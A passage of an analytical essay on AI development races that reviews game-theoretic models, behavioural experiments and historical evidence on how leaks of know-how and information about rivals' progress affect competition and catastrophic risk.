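The teams in these models choose once and can't respond to one another. Real companies can change course, and some of their leaders have said they would slow down if their rivals did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced system, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has already built.

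If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop if its rival stood still. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see this and stop too. A close rival can still lead a firm to go further. In one example, where better technology lowers a firm's costs, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at 0.51 on the technology scale, while two tied firms go no further than 0.59. In another example, a close rival makes no difference. These effects are much milder than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a tie removes all safety.

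Suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there may also be equilibria in which both stop. In the paper's example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time for the equilibrium without stopping to exist. The danger in that example is so great that a race would probably end in disaster within one unit, so even poor monitoring is enough to rule out this equilibrium. Less dangerous technology would need better monitoring.

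A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will almost always do so. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster news can make things worse. Firms may be able to agree to stop on the same day, but if news travels fairly fast, each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Even faster news solves this, because one firm can then stop first and expect the other to follow soon.

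In the example, this happens when each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping one after the other works only once it drops below about 0.6. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took *Racing to Ruin* to mean that a slowdown needs both open information about companies' progress and tools for checking it. That is a fair reading, but by the paper's numbers, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, because it could leave the delay between those two thresholds, where neither way of stopping works.

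In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on the hazard rate, which measures how dangerous it is to get ahead. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back together. Above 1, holding back is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless is not.

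In this model, a shrinking gap can be part of the safe outcome. When the firms cooperate, the leader waits or slows to the pace of safety progress, the follower catches up at full speed, and then both advance at that pace. The follower's progress adds no danger because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. If the follower will race regardless, the leader would only lose its lead by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, the leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing down until the follower catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races.

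Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose each firm can see only the models its rival has released, and firms release models some time after building them. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival finds out. If the lag is six months and developing safely means working at half of top speed, the firm that speeds up gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can both keep to the safe pace only if the lag is short enough, but if the danger is high enough, they can do so with any lag.

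Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten this lag. METR's October report on Anthropic was an example of what they have in mind.

Information about progress therefore lowers the risk in this model, although it often raises the risk in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. This is because Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and can respond only by changing their own precautions, whereas the firms in this model learn what their rivals are doing and can show restraint when their rivals do. For example, a company might hurry if it learns that a competitor is two months behind, but it might be able to pause if it learns that the same competitor has paused.

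### If every discovery spread at once

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks what would happen if know-how spread immediately and completely. In this model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable during the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

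| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, a head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

Gan fitted the model to figures for three racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, though the differences also depend on the scenario.

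The labs race because each loses more from delay than the group does. A month's delay reduces the total hazard, but a racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience accounts for about 0.25 points of that threshold. Another 0.5 arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the prize for winning. Under a common rule only impatience remains, so the labs accept a month's delay for a reduction of about 0.25 points.

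If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so the prize gives none of them a reason to hurry. Each discovery also moves all the labs closer to danger, so a lab that speeds up faces all the extra hazard it creates. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the labs choose the same pace as they would under a common rule.

This seems to contradict the *D*/*e* formula, in which a lead of zero means certain disaster. But equal teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can still get ahead of each other by cutting precautions, while labs that share everything at once can't get ahead by any means. So bringing competitors close together may be dangerous if they can still pull away from each other, and much safer if they can't.

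Hanson's leaks are partial and late, which puts them between these cases. As Gan notes, a delay gives the lab that made the discovery a head start, which restores part of the contest. With the fitted numbers, a three-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning the prize in a three-lab race from 33 to about 39 percent, and a one-year head start raises it to 55 percent. Faster leaks should therefore weaken the motive to race, even though they bring rivals closer.

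The ideal case would also be hard to maintain. At the common pace, labs spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, so a lab that kept a private project going could pull ahead quite easily. Published findings would reach foreign rivals too, which the model leaves out.

### The leader's room to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good. He was more worried about openness in code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could tighten the race around the time when advanced AI arrives. Developers might then be unable to win if they use any safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. A developer that is well ahead can stop to fix a problem and still finish first, but openness leaves it less time to do so.

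Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and he didn't conclude that developers should keep everything secret. He also separated the problem of controlling an advanced AI from the political problem of what people would do with it. A tighter race may worsen the control problem but ease the political one, because it makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology.

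In the simplest case, a leader twelve months ahead can pause for twelve months before anyone overtakes it. If leaks cut the lead to three months, it can pause for only three. This assumes that the follower can keep advancing without the leader. A follower that relied entirely on leaks would catch up with a paused leader after one leak delay and then have nothing left to copy, so the leader could pause indefinitely without being overtaken. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest when followers do a lot of research of their own.

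A long lead also doesn't guarantee that the leader will pause. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its whole advantage to be more careful because a lead has no other use in the model. A real company might prefer to use the time to get further ahead.

### What the results depend on

The *D*/*e* formula depends on there being a single, certain winner. The risk is lower when luck also affects who wins. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start cuts the risk from 75 to 49 percent. A narrow lead is also less dangerous than the formula implies if several companies can survive by serving different customers, as Hanson thought possible. But companies may race even when there is no single winner. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms go on earning money whoever is ahead, and they still race if the danger is low enough.

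The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues also assume that capabilities stay fixed, so a leak can only reduce the lead at the start of the race. The leader can't use its advantage to improve faster, which was Yudkowsky's main concern, and the follower can't fall so far behind that it changes its plans. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race that unfolds over time in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap makes the race in that model safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. This is likely because a bitter rival far behind has little hope of winning unless it takes big risks. If so, leaks between enemies could reduce the risk, the opposite of what *D*/*e* implies.

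All these models also assume that a disaster harms every competitor. This is why firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep racing towards an outcome they expect to regret. If a disaster harmed only the firms still in the race, they could escape it by leaving. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player faces the same loss, so the loss drops out of the comparison that determines when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, greater danger makes restraint easier. Firms can see each other hold back, and they keep earning while they hold back themselves, so the shared threat gives them a reason to cooperate.

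Safety also depends on whose AI can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, and find that teams choose less safety in them, partly because each relies on the other's precautions. At maximum enmity, if nobody knows anyone's capability and the loser's tests matter as much as the winner's, teams that were already cutting corners choose half as much safety as they did when only the winner's AI was dangerous. In such races, a leak that gives a less careful follower a working system could add to the danger even if it had no effect on the leader.

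## Experiments with people in simulated races

The game models assume competitors who calculate perfectly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested similar models by having people play short races for money. The races are small and artificial, but they show whether people who are ahead, behind or level behave as the theory predicts.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the AI debate. It paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. If both players chose Safe they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe they got 2 each. If they chose differently,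 the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

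| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected points each, both always Safe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 138 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

(The percentages of Unsafe choices come from a slightly smaller sample and leave out the first round.)

In the two riskier versions, 60 and 90 percent, a pair could expect far more from always choosing Safe than from always choosing Unsafe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. People chose Unsafe more often in the 10 percent version, which they added later. But 67 of the 97 people analysed in that version were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent version, so the groups may have differed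 in other ways too. The 10 percent version does not differ significantly from either of the others in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. A person's attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as after the rival had chosen Safe. Players may simply have been responding sensibly to the payoffs. In the 60 percent version, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can expect 59 points from always choosing Safe and about 49 from always choosing Unsafe. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, the player can expect 27 points from always choosing Unsafe and only 5 from always choosing Safe. The effect is also less certain than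 the first estimate suggests, because the comparable estimate is less than half as large in the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline. That estimate just misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

### Being ahead and being behind

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates point the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Across all rounds, a lead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, though that isn't significant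 either.

Part of the trouble is that players can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals. A player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times than the rival. Leaders therefore tend to be people inclined to choose Unsafe anyway, and this could hide a tendency to play more safely when ahead. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers because the rules allow no other way to win outright.

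If leaks keep followers close to the leader, followers might feel less pressure to gamble on catching up, or the race might stay so tight that everyone keeps gambling. The published analysis can't distinguish these possibilities because it assumes that gambling changes at a constant rate as a player moves from far behind to far ahead. Under that assumption, if closing the gap by one step makes the follower gamble less, it makes the leader gamble more by the same amount, and the pair's total barely changes. Testing whether level rivals gamble more than separated ones would require comparing pairs by the size of the gap, regardless of who was ahead. The existing data might allow this comparison, but the gaps would still be the result of past gambles.

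Under these rules, players in a level race have an incentive to choose Unsafe. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds get 50 points each from the prize. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player gets all 100, with a setback risk of about 7 percent in the 60 percent version and 10 percent in the 90 percent version. A follower also has an unusual reason to stay behind, because losing removes the risk. In most game models of AI races, losing doesn't protect a follower from a disaster.

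The data can roughly separate the effect of a player's position from that of the rival's latest move, and the rival's move has the clearer effect. If companies behave similarly, news that a rival is cutting corners could do more harm than news that it is ahead.

### Who tries harder in a patent race

In older experiments on patent races, players pay for research and the first to finish wins a prize. These experiments leave out safety, so they measure how hard people compete but not how much safety they would give up to win.

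Many of these experiments test a theory from Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap between them shrinks. If so, leaks that narrow the gap should make both sides work harder. Zizzo's (2002) *Racing with uncertainty* tested the theory and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and effort mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. Races also did not approach monopoly as the gap widened, which they should have done if followers were giving up. Level competitors did invest more near the end, but people in general invested more as they progressed, which the theory doesn't explain.

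Later experiments fit the theory better. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, studied races with no fixed end and several prizes, and found that investment was highest when rivals were close. Most of these races still produced one entrenched leader.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which 94 people played 470 races to a target of 16 points. In each round, a player could invest nothing, 1 point or 2 points. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research, which is a kind of leak. In theory, tied players should both invest the maximum, while a player two or more points behind should give up, allowing the leader to invest less. In the longer races, tied players invested an average of 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84.

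Followers kept trying more often than the theory predicts. When they were two points behind, they still made the maximum investment 61 percent of the time. At four points behind, this fell to 31 percent and about half of them invested nothing, so a large gap discouraged many of them. This may explain some of the disagreement with Zizzo, because an average over all followers includes those who have given up. Players who started ahead still won about 95 percent of their races, so followers' efforts rarely succeeded.

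Players invested about 0.8 points more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over than after one in which it hadn't. Knowledge spilled over only when both players had invested, so this may just show that people who were competing went on competing, rather than that leaks encourage effort. The extra point from a spillover went to both players equally, so it did not narrow the gap between them. Kassab and Xie did not vary how much knowledge leaked.

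### Sharing rewards and copying work

Two other experiments come closer to Hanson's mechanisms, one to shared payoffs and the other to leaks.

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues had pairs of people pay for a chance to move their technology up one step. A player who was behind had 30 percentage points added to that chance for free, to represent copying. The leader earned 200 points a period and the follower nothing. The researchers varied the reward for being level. In one version level players shared the 200 points, and in another they got nothing.

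When level players earned nothing, they invested 28 to 35 percent more, because getting ahead was the only way to earn. Followers invested 20 to 42 percent less, because catching up no longer earned them anything. In a separate experiment with races of 50 periods, pairs who could share were level about 10 percentage points more of the time. They also progressed more slowly, with the better player in each pair reaching step 11.7 on average, compared with 13.5 without sharing.

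Sharing therefore narrowed the gap and made level rivals compete less hard, which gives some support to Hanson's claim. But these players shared only when they were level, so sharing rewarded catching up. A company that owns part of its rival would also share in the rival's gains when it was behind, and might then have less reason to catch up.

The best evidence on leaks of know-how is a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They had 733 programmers, mathematicians and scientists compete for two weeks to improve biology software, with prizes by rank. Some groups could immediately see and reuse everything their competitors submitted, while others saw nothing until the contest ended.

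Their earlier account, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), reports that fewer people took part when intermediate results were shared, and they worked less, but the average result was better because they concentrated on the approaches that worked best. Secrecy led people to try more approaches and produced a wider spread of results. A summary by the research group Innovation Growth Lab adds that scores in the open groups rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the top.

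Copying narrowed the differences between competitors, as Hanson expected. The drop in effort also resembles what happens in Gan's model, where labs have less reason to hurry if every discovery spreads at once. But the groups had to be large, so there were few to compare. Boudreau and Lakhani also warn that the better results under openness may not carry over to other settings. Participants could see one another's scores, so the contest mixed shared know-how with information about progress. Nothing in the contest was dangerous, so it can't show whether people who work less hard are also more careful.

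### Testing the claim directly

None of these experiments varies leaks and shared payoffs separately in a race where speed is dangerous. The AI race experiment includes the danger but no leaks of know-how, and its setting differs greatly from a real company's situation. The researchers recruited individuals online for a session of about 20 minutes. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and nobody could earn more than £5 on top of a fixed payment of £2. A company answers to investors, employees and regulators, and has much more to lose.

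Role-playing exercises have richer settings. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes lessons from Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants explore possible futures for AI. But the lessons come from interviews with the three senior facilitators, which can't isolate the effect of a leak.

A direct test could keep the Safe and Unsafe choices and change the rest of the game. Players would sometimes make random discoveries that moved them forward, so a lead would not have to come from gambling. At the end of each round, the follower would automatically receive none, half or all of the leader's advantage. Separately, the winner and loser would divide the prize either 100–0 or 75–25. The experimenters would randomly assign pairs of players to the six resulting versions.

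Both players would lose everything in a setback, as in the models where a disaster harms everyone. With a 75–25 split, losing would then be worth a third as much as winning, which lowers enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* defines it, from 1 to two-thirds. A larger lead would improve a player's chance of the prize but not guarantee it. If any lead guaranteed the prize, a leader whose lead was halved by a leak would lose nothing unless the follower then overtook it. Players in all six versions would see both positions and all past moves, so that know-how would vary while information about progress stayed the same.

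The models predict different behavior in this game. If the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice* holds for real people, players should choose Unsafe more often when half the lead leaks than when none does, and less often when they share the prize. If Gan is right, they should almost stop choosing Unsafe when the whole lead leaks, because nobody can then get ahead. Leaks would automatically narrow the gap in this design, but followers who could count on them might stop trying to advance on their own. The experiment would show how much this offsets the narrowing.

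Testing fifty pairs in each version would take 600 people and cost at most £4,200 at the original rates of pay, before the recruitment platform's fees. Teams of colleagues playing for larger sums would be more like companies, but much more expensive.

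## Evidence from earlier technologies and other industries

The races in these experiments lasted minutes, and the players had little at stake. Real competitors have raced for years, sometimes centuries, with much more at stake, so history can show how much leaks limited the gaps between them. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson described a pattern in which each new way of growing gave its pioneers a smaller advantage over everyone else than the one before, and he based his own forecast on that pattern.

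Hanson divides the past into periods in which something doubled at a fairly steady pace. Animal brains began to grow this way about 600 million years ago, the human population about 2 million years ago, farming societies about 10,000 years ago and industrial economies about 200 years ago. His evidence for the early periods is in a companion post, *History of Transition Inequality*. One lineage of multicellular organisms, probably tiny at first, came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. The ancestors of living humans passed through bottlenecks of at most a few thousand individuals. Britain, by contrast, started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe.

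He suggests three causes for the decline. One is that each doubling now takes fewer generations. His essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same year, gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for hunters and gatherers, 900 for farmers and 15 for industry. At 25 years to a generation, a lead of one doubling time lasted 10,000 generations among hunters, 36 among farmers, and less than one in industry, which is too short for a family line to displace its neighbours.

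Another cause, and the most relevant here, is better sharing of information. When lineages can't learn from each other, a useful improvement spreads only if those who have it multiply and the others die out. Once the others can copy it, they survive. The last cause is interdependence. Hanson thought the real unit of the industrial revolution was Western Europe as a whole, because its countries traded too closely for one to displace the others. As the whole world comes to trade this closely, small groups should find it harder to displace others.

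### Testing the pattern

Four transitions are a small sample. Even if they were unrelated, inequality would fall at every step by chance one time in 24, or one time in six counting only the three human transitions. These odds also overstate the evidence for the theory, because Hanson knew the cases before he described the pattern.

The oldest cases are the least certain, as Hanson says in the *Spectrum* essay, and which form of life won depends on what one counts. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, bacteria 70 billion and animals 2 billion. Multicellular life clearly won if one counts carbon, but only because of plants. Animals, whose growing brains begin Hanson's series, contain very little of it.

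The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case and the hardest to reconcile with Hanson's view. Figures in Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) support him on Britain, whose share of world output rose only from about 5 percent in 1820 to about 8 percent in 1913. Over the same period, Western Europe's share rose from about 23 to 33 percent, while China's fell from about a third to 9 percent and India's from 16 to about 8. Hanson had noted that Western Europe gained more on outsiders than Britain did on its neighbours, but output figures understate the difference. The economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans had conquered 84 percent of the globe by 1914.

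Industrialization didn't cause every European conquest. Spain took Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, and Britain already ruled Bengal in the 1760s. But steamships, railways and machine guns made later conquests much cheaper, and the conquered peoples faced severe inequality.

Leaks of British industrial technology mostly narrowed the gap between countries that were already fairly close. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left for the United States anyway in 1789, having memorised the design of Arkwright's spinning machines, and other British mechanics set up works in Belgium and France. Those three countries had engineers, capital and governments that wanted factories, and they were industrialising within a few decades. India could buy British textile machinery from the 1850s but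 still fell further behind in income.

Hanson admitted that the cause based on generations depends on how long a generation is. This makes it a weak guide to AI. He thought the next growth mode might double the economy every week to every month. If a copied AI counts as a new generation, and copying takes an hour, a doubling time of one week contains 168 generations, over four times as many as farming had. If a generation means a newly trained model that takes months to build, the same week contains less than one. The *Spectrum* essay predicts "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects" among copied minds, because investors would make many copies of the few most productive ones. This prediction is about the minds, not the companies that own them, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in inequality.

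### How fast ordinary inventions leak

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon rivals learned about their work, and published the results in 1985 in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

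The first figure concerns progress information, and the second concerns know-how. The firms Mansfield studied could not hide either for long. However, both figures rely on what firms believed about their rivals. A firm may never find out that a competitor has learned something, or it may blame a leak for what the competitor worked out alone.

Imitation itself adds a further lag, as Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004) point out in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*. Mansfield also measured this lag, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, in a study published in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, choosing firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would take.

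In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield defines imitation time as the time from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product goes on sale. Imitation cost includes everything from research to building the plant and starting up marketing. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as creating it and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the original time or longer than the original.

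Suppose a firm spends three years developing a product, and its rivals start work only when the details leak a year after launch. Imitating the product takes them 70 percent of the original development time, or about 25 months, so they reach the market about three years after the leader. Most of that delay comes after the leak. A three-year delay roughly fits another of Mansfield's findings, that 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample had imitators within four years.

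For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had practical experience with related products that no patent disclosed and outsiders couldn't easily get. The firms estimated that a patent typically added 11 percent to a rival's costs, or 30 percent in drugs, which is less than people commonly assume. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to publish its secrets.

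Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business what protected them from imitation. Outside chemicals and drugs, few rated patents highly. They put more trust in being first and in learning by producing, and for manufacturing processes they also rated secrecy above patents. Processes are easier to hide because a rival can buy a product and take it apart, but has to get inside the factory to see how it is made. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that American firms were more reluctant to send processes abroad than products because they found it much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was copying a process.

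Mansfield also found that industries whose products were quick and cheap to imitate tended to have low concentration, meaning that a few firms did not hold most of the market. This is perhaps the nearest thing in ordinary industry to a test of Hanson's claim. He called the relationship surprisingly close, though his data were limited. Causation may also run the other way, because an industry with many firms has more suppliers and more staff changing jobs, which makes copying easier.

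*Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* (von Hippel, 2005) collects cases in which competing firms voluntarily gave their designs away. Between 1850 and 1875, English ironmasters built taller furnaces and blew in hotter air, and their employees reported the designs and results at professional meetings. The designs would have been hard to keep secret anyway, since the contractors who built the furnaces knew them and consulting engineers moved from firm to firm. In Cornwall, mine managers started a monthly journal to publish improvements to the steam engines that pumped water out of their mines.

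Von Hippel argues that when several firms know roughly the same thing, the firm with the least to lose by revealing it decides how long it stays secret. A leader that guards a method closely may still lose its advantage because a weaker competitor, or a company in another business, publishes something similar. This is most likely when few of the firms that know the method expect to gain much from secrecy, so it may be less likely in a race for one enormous prize, where all the participants might expect to gain a lot.

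Leaks may also be slower than Mansfield's firms believed. A study by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan covers about 2.4 million scientific papers from leading American universities and 230,000 from the country's biggest research firms, published between 1981 and 1999. The researchers measured how long other papers took to cite each one. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers, against 4.8 years for patented technology. Computer science was the slowest field at over four years, and physics the fastest at under two. A citation appears only after somebody has read the work, used it and published the result, so these figures overstate how long knowledge takes to spread. But they suggest that knowledge moves between firms faster through open publication than through leaks and patents.

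### When knowledge spreads more slowly

If leaks limit inequality, inequality should grow where leaks weaken. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates think this has happened in the United States since about 1980. Over that period, a few firms took larger shares of many markets, profits rose relative to wages, fewer new firms started, and the most productive firms increased their lead over the others.

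Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, look for a common cause of changes in US business dynamism, using a model in which a leader and a follower compete in each industry. Both can invest in better technology, and the follower sometimes catches up without investing, by learning what the leader knows. In a simplified example, suppose the leader moves ahead one step a year and a follower who does no research has a one in three chance each year of catching up completely. The gap then grows for about three years on average before it closes. If the chance falls to one in five, the gap grows for about five years.

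In *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism* (2021), Akcigit and Ates separate two effects of slower knowledge diffusion. The composition effect is that more industries have one firm far ahead. The incentive effect is that firms change how hard they work to innovate, depending on the gap between them. A firm level with its rival has more to gain from pulling ahead, because it will keep its lead for longer. A firm far behind may give up, and then the leader has less reason to hurry. Slower diffusion can therefore make close rivals work harder and still reduce innovation overall, because fewer industries have close rivals.

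Akcigit and Ates infer changes in diffusion from a model instead of observing them directly. They fit the model to the American economy of around 1980 and then change one factor at a time: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate at which followers learn from leaders. Each change produces a different pattern of trends, and slower learning best reproduces the observed pattern. This method can't identify a cause that is missing from the model.

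They do offer some separate evidence that leading firms used patents to keep knowledge from spreading. The firms with the most patents took a growing share of new ones, and the nature of patents changed, especially after 2000, in ways that suggest this strategy. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising the work, adds that a large firm can buy a promising patent and leave the technology unused. If this is right, a leader can partly control how fast its knowledge leaks.

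EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) repeated the argument for policymakers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, responded with a long rebuttal, *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024). ITIF questions the method that ties the trends to diffusion, and argues that a widening productivity gap can be a good thing and has not reduced innovation. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a gap can be good for consumers and still leave one firm far ahead.

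In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), the OECD economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found a similar gap across about two dozen rich countries. For each industry and year, they compared the most productive 5 percent of firms, regardless of country, with all the others.

| Annual growth in output per worker, 2001–2013 | Top 5 percent of firms | All other firms | Growth in the ratio between them over 12 years |
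|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | about 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | about 46% |

Andrews and colleagues still found a widening productivity gap between the leading firms and the rest after adjusting for machinery, which can raise output per worker, and for prices, which can make a firm look more productive. Overall productivity growth was weaker in the industries with the widest gaps. It should have been strong if the leaders were pulling ahead for reasons unconnected with how much the rest could learn. The gap also grew most where governments had done least to open markets to competition.

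This suggests slower diffusion but doesn't prove it. Other firms may learn as much as before about what the leaders do but find that knowledge harder to use, because it depends on software, data and unwritten experience. The firms in the top 5 percent also change from year to year, so a growing gap doesn't mean the same firms stay ahead.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project is a good test of how far secrecy can protect a lead. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, stood on an isolated plateau in New Mexico. The army censored the mail and told most workers on the project only what they needed to know for their own tasks.

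Secrecy around work on the atomic bomb itself gave away some information about progress. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. Soviet agents in London had already passed on British findings that a bomb was feasible.

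Spies then passed technical details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, had independently passed on information about the same design. Both acted mainly from political conviction. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied rough sketches of parts. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

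The crucial design leaked almost at once, but the Soviet bomb still came four years later. The dates of the main steps help explain why.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4.1 |
| First reactor for making plutonium in quantity | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3.7 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4.1 |
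| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3.1 |

The Americans took about ten months to get from their first large plutonium reactor to a nuclear test. The Soviets took over fourteen, although they had the bomb design before they started, because they had to wait for plutonium. The United States soon had three large reactors making it, and the Soviet Union had one.

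Even with a description of a bomb, Soviet workers, many of them prisoners, still had to make very pure graphite and build uranium mines, reactors, and chemical plants that could handle intensely radioactive fuel. According to *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, the two American sites that made bomb fuel took over 80 percent of the wartime budget of about $1.9 billion. Los Alamos, the source of the most valuable leaks, took about 4 percent.

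The Soviet physicists also had to check the intelligence they received, since it might have been mistaken or planted. Their scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could show it to only a few colleagues, and the rest repeated experiments and calculations without knowing that an answer existed.

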